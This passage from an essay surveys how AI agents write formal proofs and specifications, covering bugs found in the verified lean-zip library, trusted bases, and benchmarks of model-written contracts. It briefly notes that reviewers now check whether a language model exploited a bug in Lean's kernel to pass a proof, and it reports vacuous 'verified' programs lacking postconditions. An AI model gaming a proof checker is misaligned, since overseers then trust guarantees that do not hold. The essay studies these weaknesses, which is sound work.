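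The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean over four weeks, though Kohli and Chaudhuri give the figure as "over three million". The proofs depend on security specifications and a model of the processor, which Lean can't check. These total about 26,000 lines, 1/250 the length of the proof, but would still fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the specification that people had approved. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the code for closer human review. *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article (Schock, 2026), reports that Signal employees gave feedback on the methodology. Such feedback is weaker than approval of the specification itself, which would make the specification an intent contract for Signal. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, did say that the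 work had increased his confidence in the code's privacy protections.

The researchers also put two old bugs back into test copies of the program. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is evidence that those theorems aren't vacuous (so weak that almost any program would satisfy them), although two bugs are a small sample.

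### A verified program with two bugs

lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It implements zlib, the same format as the Linux code that Claude verified. One of its main theorems is, in simplified form:

```
if data is smaller than 1 GB,
   then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

In other words, if data below that size is compressed at any level and then decompressed, the result is exactly the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested the library by giving it to a Claude agent with a set of bug-finding tools. The theorems and documentation were removed first, so that the agent wouldn't learn the code had been verified and give up early.

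The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory faults in the verified code, which is impressive because compression libraries have a long history of them. The theorem above concerns only the output, not memory, so it doesn't fully explain this result. Lean's type system also prevents many memory errors in ordinary Lean code, and the agent credited it with removing whole classes of bugs.

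However, the agent found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array has a 24-byte header. But 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space, overwriting whatever lies beyond it.

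A 156-byte ZIP file with a false compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 in its header can trigger the bug. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to a test build of 11 April 2026, and a fix was pending when kirancodes wrote about it.

No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug, because the theorems describe Lean functions and the bug is in the runtime, a separate C++ program. Lean's kernel checks that the functions have the stated property, but not that the runtime executes them correctly. The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof depends on but doesn't prove correct.

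The second bug was in lean-zip's own code. Its archive parser, which opens a ZIP file and finds the compressed data inside, reads the size from the file and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual length. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program makes this check first and handles the file without trouble.

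This bug was in the archive parser, not the trusted base, and nobody had written any theorems about the parser. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not files from other sources. Trying to prove that the parser never requests more memory than the file could need would have exposed the bug, because the proof would have failed.

kirancodes compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, in which random tests found bugs in the parts of the compiler that its developers hadn't verified but none in the verified optimisation passes. Both cases suggest that proofs work very well for the code and properties they cover. The hard part for users is knowing which ones those are.

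### "Formally verified" is an incomplete description

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified". The accurate phrase, he writes, is "formally verifying X properties of Y". For lean-zip, X would be that decompression reverses compression for data under 1 GB, and Y would be the two Lean functions. A user who read that description would have less reason to assume the library could safely open a stranger's ZIP file.

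Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but he thinks its results are harder to check than those of testing. A bug report is a claim that at least one input makes the program fail, and anyone can check it by running that input. A proof is a claim that no such input exists. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to check the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of these could make the proof worthless without any visible sign. Keles mentions that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model has exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Many validate the proofs with an additional tool, comparator.

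One way to put less in the trusted base is to prove things about compiled programs, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did. Leip (2026) argues for this approach in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. A compiler bug can turn a correct source program into a faulty compiled one, and a proof about the compiled program covers any such mistake. The same processor model also works for programs in any language, so researchers don't need to build and trust a separate model for each language.

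The difference is easiest to see by comparing what each kind of proof takes on trust:

| | Dafny program | lean-zip | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of the property | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Tool that checks the proof | verifier and solver trusted | Lean's kernel trusted | Lean's or Rocq's kernel trusted |
| Compiler | trusted | trusted | not trusted |
| Language runtime | trusted | trusted | covered where it is part of the program |
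| Operating system and processor | trusted | trusted | trusted to match a formal model |

If lean-zip's developers had tried to prove that the compiled library never writes outside its memory, the proof would have had to cover the runtime, and it would have failed at the faulty sum. Proving only the round-trip theorem about the compiled library would still have left out the archive parser.

Working with compiled programs is harder. Leip and colleagues at the security firm Zellic and their partner V12 proved a security property of a program for x86, the type of processor in most servers and many personal computers. Even a simple C program on x86 runs a lot of library code before it reaches `main`, the function where the programmer's code begins. One library function that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the processor they chose. The RISC-V equivalent in a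 simpler library has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

Their theorem covers every run of the program from start to finish, provided that the computer has the same type of processor they used for development, the operating system never refuses certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash before it reaches `main`, although it limits what the program can do up to that point. Leip states these limits openly, and they show how much the word "verified" leaves out even when the trusted base is small.

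Keles agrees that proofs about compiled programs help, but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem. Someone still has to check the models of the processor and the operating system, and choose the right property to prove. The two bugs in lean-zip support his view. A smaller trusted base would have helped with the first, but the second needed a person or an agent to think of the archive parser and state what it should do.

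*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model translate one of the company's software packages into Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider the method excellent for finding them. But they argue that such a run doesn't show that the remaining code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if experts are still needed, though lean-zip independently supports their argument.

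Keles also worries that the old ways of judging a verified system no longer work. When researchers announced that they had verified CompCert or seL4, others could reasonably assume that the properties were worth proving, because the work took years, the researchers' reputations depended on it, other experts reviewed it, and later projects built on it. Even those systems turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than the same small community can examine.

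He therefore wants every announcement to list what its authors have proved and what they have assumed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did this, as did the developers of SP1, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The SP1 list included Lean's kernel, the developers' own translation of the official RISC-V specification, and less common assumptions, such as the correctness of certain lookup tables. The Ethereum Foundation then went through the code and made its own list of the proofs' assumptions. Such a review takes expert time, but much less than reading the proofs would.

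Some requirements aren't suitable for proof, even if the list is complete. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can describe exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. In the chat application from the property-based tests, a developer could prove that the "remove" button appears only for members who have permission to use it, but the people who use the application have to judge whether the button is easy to find.

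## How well do language models write specifications?

Tests and proofs can check a requirement only after someone has stated it precisely, and most software has no such specification. A language model can write one by recording what the code does, but it may then record a bug as a requirement. It can also work out what the code should do from a description, such as the original request or the documentation, but it may misread that description.

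### Contracts inferred from code

Tools inferred contracts from programs long before language models could. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, runs a program, records the values of its variables and reports conditions that held in every run. It checks only conditions that fit a fixed set of patterns, such as one variable equalling the difference between two others.

Suppose `withdraw` wrongly takes an extra 2 on amounts over 100. Daikon can report the contract the bank wanted, `balance = old balance - amount`, only if none of the calls it records triggers the bug. A single withdrawal of 200 contradicts that condition, so Daikon discards it and may report only that the balance falls.

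A language model can do the same job by reading the code. SpecGen, for example, has GPT-3.5 propose a contract for a Java program and revise it each time a verifier fails to prove it. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, report that this worked for about 72% of the programs in SpecGen's evaluation. But Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, argue that such tools can't find bugs, because they refine the contract until it agrees with the code. For `withdraw`, the model might begin with the correct postcondition. The verifier would reject it because of the extra charge, and the model would then add the charge to the contract.

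A contract inferred from code can still detect later changes in behavior. This is useful when someone rewrites a program and wants the new version to behave exactly like the old one, including its bugs.

### Contracts derived from a description

In 2024, Endres and colleagues asked models to turn documentation into postconditions. Some of these postconditions distinguished faulty code from corrected code for 64 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, this was one bug in eight, and Daikon had missed some of them. For example, GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that failed on a faulty method in the Apache Commons Math library, which lost some of a line's precision when reversing it.

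These postconditions caught the bugs because the documentation and the code disagreed, so the method depends on correct documentation. The models were also unreliable. For real-world functions, even the best configuration, given ten attempts, produced a postcondition that passed all the tests only 75% of the time.

Endres and colleagues asked for postconditions alone, which can cause false alarms when a verifier searches all possible inputs for a violation. Richter and Wehrheim give the example of a function that converts a time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of the clock's hands, with a bug that affected times from 12:00 onwards. GPT-5 (Chat) wrote a reasonable postcondition, that every angle must be at least 0 and less than 360 degrees. The verifier reported a violation at hour −1, minute −1 and second −1, which was a false alarm because no such time exists. When the model wrote a full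 contract, with a precondition that limited the input to real times, the verifier reported a violation at 12:00:00, which exposed the bug.

The researchers compared the two approaches on the 164 Python problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on 31 bugs that programmers had made while solving introductory exercises. The verifier was CrossHair, which analyses a Python program's possible paths. They called a specification sound if CrossHair found no violation in the correct program within 60 seconds. These are the results for GPT-5 (Chat):

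| | Postcondition alone | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications that pass every test on correct code | 86.6% | 89.0% |
| Specifications that are sound | 13.0% | 81.1% |
| Mutants the verifier detects | 11.3% | 73.0% |
| Real bugs the verifier finds | 3 of 31 | 14 of 31 |

The first row shows almost no difference because the tests contain only valid inputs. The gap in the second row is partly due to the definition of soundness, which counts a specification with no precondition as unsound whenever the function restricts its input. But when the researchers added the correct preconditions to both kinds of specification, the full contracts were still sound about 10 percentage points more often. Models that had to write a full contract tended to split the postcondition into several simple assertions, which were more often correct.

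CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the 31 bugs even with contracts written by people, so finding 14 is better than it looks. Preconditions made much less difference to Pynguin, a tool that generates test inputs. It found 8 bugs with GPT-5's full contracts and 6 with the postconditions alone. With GPT-4o's specifications, it found 9 bugs without preconditions and 7 with them, because it spent much of its time searching for inputs that satisfied the preconditions.

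### Sound but too weak

A specification that raises no false alarms may still miss real errors. For a function that should return the largest prime factor of a number, one model-written postcondition required only that the result be a prime factor. For the input 12, it accepts 2 as well as the correct answer, 3.

To measure this weakness, Richter and Wehrheim tested the contracts on mutants, in this case faulty programs that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written for the same problems, typically about 55 per problem. Of GPT-5's sound contracts, 39.5% rejected every mutant. One sentence in the paper gives this as a share of all contracts, but the table and the definition of the measure both refer to sound ones. Since 81.1% of the contracts were sound, only about 32% of all contracts were sound and rejected every mutant.

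Even the 39.5% is favourable, because the researchers supplied inputs known to expose each mutant. It fell to 29.9% when CrossHair had to find the inputs itself. Rejecting every mutant is a demanding standard, though, and a contract that catches 50 of 55 faulty programs would still be useful.

### How models misread a description

Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models for full preconditions and postconditions, written as Python functions. They adapted 40 tasks from HumanEval, changing the details so that a model couldn't recall an answer from its training data. The models didn't see the program's code. Each model tried every task ten times, and an attempt counted as correct if it agreed with a human-written solution on every test.

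Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 78% correct attempts. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, scored 47%. These models were already old when the study appeared, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but their mistakes are informative.

One task was to find the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as the same letter repeated at least twice in a row. None of the 24 models wrote a correct postcondition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 came close, but their postconditions counted "11" as a stutter, even though the description specified letters. Another task was to replace spaces with a dash, and some of Claude's attempts treated a vertical tab, a rarely used formatting character, as a space. The researchers concede that the description was ambiguous.

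A person could easily make the same mistakes, and hand-written tests may not catch them. Of Claude's answers that passed the hand-written tests, 9.6% failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

Sometimes nobody can tell from the description alone whether the contract or the code is wrong. Richter and Wehrheim found a square-root function whose documentation promised a result precise up to a given margin. The model's contract required the squared result to differ from the input by less than the margin, but the code also allowed a difference equal to the margin. For the square root of 2 with a margin of 0.25, the function returned 1.5, whose square is 2.25, exactly 0.25 too high. The person who wanted the function has to decide whether that is close enough.

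### Specifications for a proof assistant

Python is familiar to language models, but *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on specifications in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. The test again used HumanEval's 164 problems, this time giving the models both the description and a correct program.

One of the problems is to sort every third element of a list and leave the others where they are. A full specification needs three conditions:

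- The output contains the same elements as the input.
- The elements at positions not divisible by three haven't moved.
- The elements at positions divisible by three are in order.

Positions start at 0, so [9,1,2,3] should become [3,1,2,9]. If a model forgets the first condition, the specification also accepts [0,1,2,0].

To pass, a specification had to compile in Rocq, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that the specification accepted every correct output in the tests, an average of 756 per problem. A specification also failed if Gemini could prove that the specification accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

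| Model | Specifications that compile | Specifications that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 1.22% |

These scores greatly understate how often the specifications were right. Experts had written and reviewed their own specifications for all 164 problems, but Gemini proved that these accepted all the correct outputs for only 30.49% of the problems. Gemini's own score of 28.05% is therefore close to the highest this test could give.

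The first test for each problem gives a fairer comparison, because it needs only one proof. Gemini completed that proof for 75.6% of the experts' specifications and for 100 (78%) of the 128 specifications it wrote that compiled. Those 128 may have been for easier problems, but these results suggest that Gemini's main difficulty was writing valid Rocq. Older models had even more trouble with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which led Prasetya and colleagues' comparison in Python, wrote valid Rocq less than a fifth of the time.

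In Yang and colleagues' study, every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also rejected all the wrong ones, whereas weak contracts were common in Richter and Wehrheim's experiment. The tests probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues used only ten wrong outputs per problem, and they didn't require a proof when Gemini judged that a specification rejected an output.

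### Writing the specification, the code and the proof

Someone who wants verified software from a short request needs a correct specification, correct code and a proof that connects them. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, tested models on all three with 189 programming problems in Lean. A year later, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, did the same with 1,006 competition problems in Rust, using the verifier Verus. The table gives the best general-purpose model's success rate in each benchmark on a single attempt:

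| Task | VERINA: OpenAI o3 | VeriContest: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 72.6% | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | 52.3% | 57.16% |
| Prove given code against a given specification | 4.9% | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 3.2% | 6.76% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the problems and languages differ. Within VeriContest, however, the last row is about what the others would predict. If success at each task were independent, GPT-5.5 would complete all three 0.9751 × 0.5716 × 0.1382 = 7.7% of the time. (An earlier version of VeriContest gave lower figures, including 48.31% for specifications and 5.29% for all three tasks.)

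Proof is no longer an obstacle for newer models. In October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the benchmark's code and specifications into Lean (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*), producing 1,325 theorems that covered 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The test was easier in some ways than the original one. Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 versions of each proof, whereas GPT-5.5 had a single attempt in Verus. But these advantages don't fully explain the improvement, since Opus 5.5 needed only one submission for 71% of the theorems. The researchers also tried Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it failed on only one.

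Proof therefore no longer limits the combined task. If GPT-5.5 wrote the code and the specification and another model could always supply the proof, the combined success rate would be roughly 0.9751 × 0.5716, or 56%. Nearly all the failures would come from the specification.

In Serbanuta and colleagues' experiment, an automatic translator couldn't handle 239 of the Verus specifications, so agents running on Opus 5.5 rewrote them for the new verifier. The researchers' tests and reviews found none that were wrong or weaker than the original, which suggests that unfamiliar notation is becoming less of a problem. But the researchers supplied specifications that already settled what the program should do, so the experiment doesn't show how well Opus 5.5 writes them from a description. That is harder to automate, because an English description may not say what the program should do.

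### Does a contract lead to better code?

Writing a contract first might also help a model write correct code, by making it consider the requirements before the implementation. Ye and colleagues found that models wrote better code when given a correct, human-written specification along with the description. Model-written specifications were generally less useful. Seeing correct code gave models little or no help with writing the specification.

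Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, studied contracts that models write for themselves. They gave five open models 1,007 competition problems and compared three conditions. In the first, the model wrote code directly from the description. In the second, it wrote a contract, then wrote code from both the contract and the description. In the third, a copy of the model that they had trained on 2,056 examples of good contracts wrote the contract, and also checked and repaired its own work. The original model wrote the code in all three conditions.

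| Model | No contract | Its own contract | Trained copy's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 14.60% | 15.59% | 17.87% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 17.97% | 18.67% | 21.05% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 15.59% | 15.89% | 17.68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15.79% | 16.19% | 17.38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.66% | 19.76% | 21.15% |

The percentages are the share of problems solved. A model's own contract raised this share by 0.10 to 0.99 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-27B solved just one more problem. Training and repair raised the total gain to 1.49 to 3.27 points. All five models improved at each step, which is some evidence that the effect is real. However, each model wrote only one program per problem in each condition, and small changes in a prompt can shift results by as much as these gains.

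The contracts were often wrong, which may be why they helped so little. Even after training and repair, people judged only 17% to 42% of them correct, depending on the model. The model solved 25% to 36% of the problems when the contract was correct, but fewer than 19% for each kind of faulty contract. Better contracts may not be the cause of the difference, because an easy problem makes both the contract and the code easier to write.

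In one faulty contract, the English explanation correctly described a calculation over every contiguous section of a list, but the machine-readable condition did the calculation only once. The code that followed was also wrong. Such a mismatch is especially dangerous in an intent contract, because a person might approve the English without noticing that the computer is checking something else.

These were small models that solved at most a fifth of the problems unaided. A model like GPT-5.5, which writes correct code for 97.51% of VeriContest's problems, has much less room to improve on such tasks. Contracts are therefore more useful for checking its code than for improving it.

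### Why data formats are easier

Models can write more dependable specifications when the language lets them describe only one kind of thing. 3DGen, the system that turns internet standards into verified parsers, works this way. One of the formats it covers is DNS, which translates names like example.com into network addresses. In a DNS message, each part of a name starts with a byte that gives its length, which can be at most 63, followed by that many bytes of text. In 3D, the notation that 3DGen's agents write, that rule could look like this:

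```
typedef struct _Label {
    UINT8 length { length <= 63 };
    UINT8 text[:byte-size length];
} Label;
```

According to Lahiri, a tool generates test data from the agents' draft description, and the agents use the results to correct the draft. A compiler called EverParse then produces a parser in C or Rust that provably follows the description and never reads outside its memory.

The narrow domain makes the job easier. A format description consists mostly of fields, sizes and limits, so a model has few chances to make complicated mistakes. The description is also short enough to compare with the standard line by line. And the model doesn't have to write the parser or find its loop invariants, because EverParse generates the code and its guarantees.

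The compiler also adds checks that a programmer might forget, such as the size check missing from lean-zip's archive parser. A parser generated from the description above rejects a label whose stated length exceeds the remaining data.

The source material also helps. Internet standards are public documents written so that strangers can build compatible programs, so they answer most of the questions that a request like "remove duplicates" leaves open. A standard can still be ambiguous, and an agent can still copy a limit incorrectly. If the description allowed lengths up to 64, EverParse would produce a parser that provably accepts labels the standard forbids.

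## How can anyone tell whether a specification is right?

A single example can show that a specification is wrong. For instance, if a specification for DNS labels allows up to 64 bytes, a 64-byte label will pass, and anyone familiar with the DNS standard will know that it should fail.

### Scoring a specification on right and wrong outputs

Lahiri builds two measures on this idea. A specification is sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Nobody can try every input, so Lahiri defines both properties for a set of tests, each of which pairs an input i with a correct output o. Altering the correct outputs gives a set of wrong ones, written o′. For a specification S:

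```
sound on the tests:     S(i, o) is true for every correct output o
complete on the tests:  S(i, o′) is false for every wrong output o′
```

The wrong outputs are mutants, like the altered programs researchers use to judge a set of tests. A specification's completeness score is the share of mutants it rejects. A good specification has to score well on both soundness and completeness. The condition `True` accepts every correct output but rejects no mutants, while `False` rejects every mutant and every correct output too. Neither measure needs a program, so a team can score a specification before anyone writes the code.

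Lahiri's own postcondition for removing duplicates makes a good test case. It consists of two assertions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], they give these verdicts:

| Output | Fault | First assertion | Second assertion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | none | holds | holds | accepted |
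| [1,2,3,4] | keeps a 2 | fails | holds | rejected |
| [1,3] | omits 4 | holds | fails | rejected |
| [] | omits everything | holds | fails | rejected |
| [4,3,1] | changes the order | holds | holds | accepted |
| [1,1,3,4] | repeats 1 | holds | holds | accepted |

The postcondition is sound on this test because it accepts [1,3,4]. If order matters, it rejects three of the five wrong outputs, so its completeness score is 60%. The score would have been 100% if the only mutants had been [1,2,3,4], [1,3] and the empty list. Because the score depends on the choice of mutants, Lahiri argues that they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make. The output [1,2,3,4] does, since a language model's usual one-line answer produces it.

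Even experts overlook such gaps. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny contract for a function that finds the elements common to two arrays. The contract required that if an element was in the result, it was in both arrays, and that the result had no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays. Automated scoring exposed the problem, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it. In the same evaluation, the scoring found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

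### Who decides whether order matters?

The output [4,3,1] counts as a mutant only if the person wanted the numbers in their original order. If any order is acceptable, [4,3,1] is correct, and a contract that rejected it would be unsound. The postcondition then rejects three of the four remaining mutants, so its score rises to 75%.

The person who asked to "remove duplicates" has to decide whether the remaining numbers should stay in their original order or be sorted in ascending order. No calculation can settle this, because the request doesn't specify an order and the example [1,3,4] fits both.

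If any order is acceptable, comparing sorted lists rejects all four wrong outputs. If the original order matters, the comparison with a simple model from the property-based tests rejects all five:

```python
assert result == [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

But here is a correct program for the same job:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
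```

The contract is almost a copy of the program, so anyone who can't judge the program by reading it will have the same trouble with the contract. A model that misread the request would probably make the same mistake in both. Lahiri's two assertions catch fewer errors, but each is a single claim that a person can consider separately.

A complete contract can be much shorter than the program it checks. For example, a contract for a fast sorting program only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input.

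### Proofs with no postcondition

A contract can be much weaker than Lahiri's and still satisfy a verifier. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and then translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned a predicate (a named true-or-false condition) or function from the accompanying specification. On two other sets of problems, the figures were 2.7% and 2.3%.

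The prompt is probably the reason. It included an example from the original method in which a function had no postcondition, and `expect` statements listed its results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes such statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern, and 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny proved, for example, that the code would finish, but it proved no general rule about what the code would return.

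Most of the code was still right, since 92.6% of the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests. But anyone who trusted a program because it was "verified" would have been relying on a proof that established almost nothing about the program's answers.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without a link to the specification. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete description that uses no predicate. A postcondition can also use a predicate that is always true, so a link doesn't guarantee meaning. The caution about unlinked postconditions applies to only 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval programs, because the other unlinked programs had no postcondition that could have been meaningful.

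The researchers' system rejects any component whose postcondition lacks such a link. In trials on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% (124 of 1,080) of the programs that passed both the verifier and the link check still failed hidden tests in one set, and 14.8% (229 of 1,545) did in the other.

Weak predicates could explain these failures. In one of the researchers' examples, a predicate named `MaxCorrect` accepts any result that isn't negative, so a function can return 0 as the largest number in [5,3,7]. The link check can't catch this because it checks for the predicate's name, not its meaning. But the failures could also come from the translation into Rust or mistakes in the tests, and the experiment didn't separate these causes.

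### Running the postcondition

Running a postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs tests its meaning more directly. Xie and colleagues did this for VeriContest with Post2Exe, a tool that translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program.

The wrong outputs came from three sources. A language model wrote five plausible but faulty solutions to each problem, another tool made small changes to correct code, and changing correct outputs directly produced the rest. The median problem had about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

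People had already reviewed VeriContest's specifications for completeness, but this process found 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns [−1,−1] if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9,−8].

Post2Exe can translate 85% of VeriContest's postconditions. It can't handle conditions that range over infinitely many values, so people have to review those. It also can't reveal that a postcondition accepts a wrong output if no test includes that output.

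Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe on 1,316 programs that had both a proof and a perfect score on the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, or 41%, also had a specification that passed the checks on its precondition and postcondition. The specifications of the other programs could not be trusted to catch a wrong answer.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) scores contracts without translating them. For each test, the tool replaces the body of a Java function with a stub that fixes one input and one output. The verifier then tries to prove that the contract accepts this pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, the test doesn't count. This avoids the problem with expert-written Rocq specifications, which looked wrong when a model merely failed to find a proof.

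Spec-Harness scores a specification separately on accepting valid inputs, rejecting invalid inputs, accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong outputs. In one example, a function switches the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's contract for this function required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it allowed "b" to become "Q". Its precondition also excluded "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted this contract. Unlike a single score, the separate scores show that the postcondition needs to be stricter and the precondition looser.

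Misu and colleagues applied the tool to nearly 15,000 verified contracts from two older inference tools and six language models. Of these contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Agents can use the scores to improve their contracts. When Codex had access to the scores, the share of tasks for which it wrote a verified contract that met this standard rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one, as measured with tests it hadn't seen. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% on the easier benchmark, but the share of its contracts that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

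Spec-Harness can't detect that a program does the wrong job, because it runs that same program to find out which outputs are correct. If the program keeps one copy of each number, a contract that requires this gets a perfect score and Lahiri's contract fails. The tool also doesn't check which data a function may change or which exceptions it may raise.

### Preconditions that exclude every input

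If no input satisfies a contract's precondition, every program meets the contract. A set of tests that examines only the postcondition will miss this.

In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a simple requirement to demonstrate the problem: given an integer x, return any larger integer y. They wrote several contracts for it and tested each on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, using x + 1 and x + 2 as correct outputs for each input and x and x − 1 as wrong ones.

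| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| True | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| False | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The contract in the last row has perfect postcondition scores, but it accepts none of the inputs the function needs to handle. Only the score for required inputs reveals this, and that score covers only the inputs somebody thought to list. The flaw is most dangerous in a proof, since a team that enforced the same contract at runtime would see the first call fail.

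Misu and colleagues found real cases of this in contracts from Houdini, an older tool that starts with many possible conditions and deletes the ones a verifier disproves. A verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini had the highest verification rate in their comparison, 94% on the easier benchmark, but 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition also had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

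Nair and colleagues wrote their contracts by hand, so the table doesn't show how often language models make this mistake. Models seem to rarely write preconditions that no input can satisfy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, found them in about 0.1% of 7,081 model-written contracts that Verus had accepted. Preconditions that exclude only some valid inputs are probably more common.

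A bad score can also come from a fault in the testing software. Nair and colleagues examined 756 attempts by GPT-5.6 to write Lean specifications. Of the 469 attempts with failing scores, 357 had an explicit error from the test software in their records. One specification, for a function that removes repeats and sorts the rest, ruled out the wrong output [2,2,5]. It still scored zero on rejecting wrong outputs, because Lean could not find a way to evaluate the test.

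### Contracts that are too strict, and references that are wrong

A proof can compare two contracts on every input and output. Wang and colleagues compared each model-written contract with a reference contract that came with the problem. If the reference has precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀, and the model's contract has P and Q, Verus tries to prove four statements:

```
P₀ → P    and    P → P₀
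Q₀ → Q    and    Q → Q₀
```

If all four proofs succeed, the contracts are equivalent. (Wang and colleagues reverse Lahiri's meanings of "sound" and "complete".) They also ran each contract on right and wrong outputs and looked for conditions that were always true or always false.

Of the contracts that Verus accepted, 42.3% passed all these checks. The true share of good contracts may be higher. Of those that failed, 55% did so only because Verus couldn't prove the contracts equivalent, which doesn't show that they differ.

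The tests alone were a weaker check. They rejected 23.6% of the contracts, but of those that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to their references. To find out what the tests missed, the researchers made 943 changes to contracts known to be right. The tests detected 82% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made a postcondition too strict.

For example, suppose the duplicate-removal function may return its numbers in any order, but the current program happens to keep the original order. A contract that demands the original order is then too strict, yet every output of the program satisfies it. The mistake causes trouble only later, when someone writes a faster program that returns the numbers in a different order and the contract rejects it. A test can catch the error only if it includes a correct output that the current program doesn't produce, such as [4,3,1]. Nair and colleagues'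 tests included both x + 1 and x + 2, which exposed the contract that allowed only x + 1.

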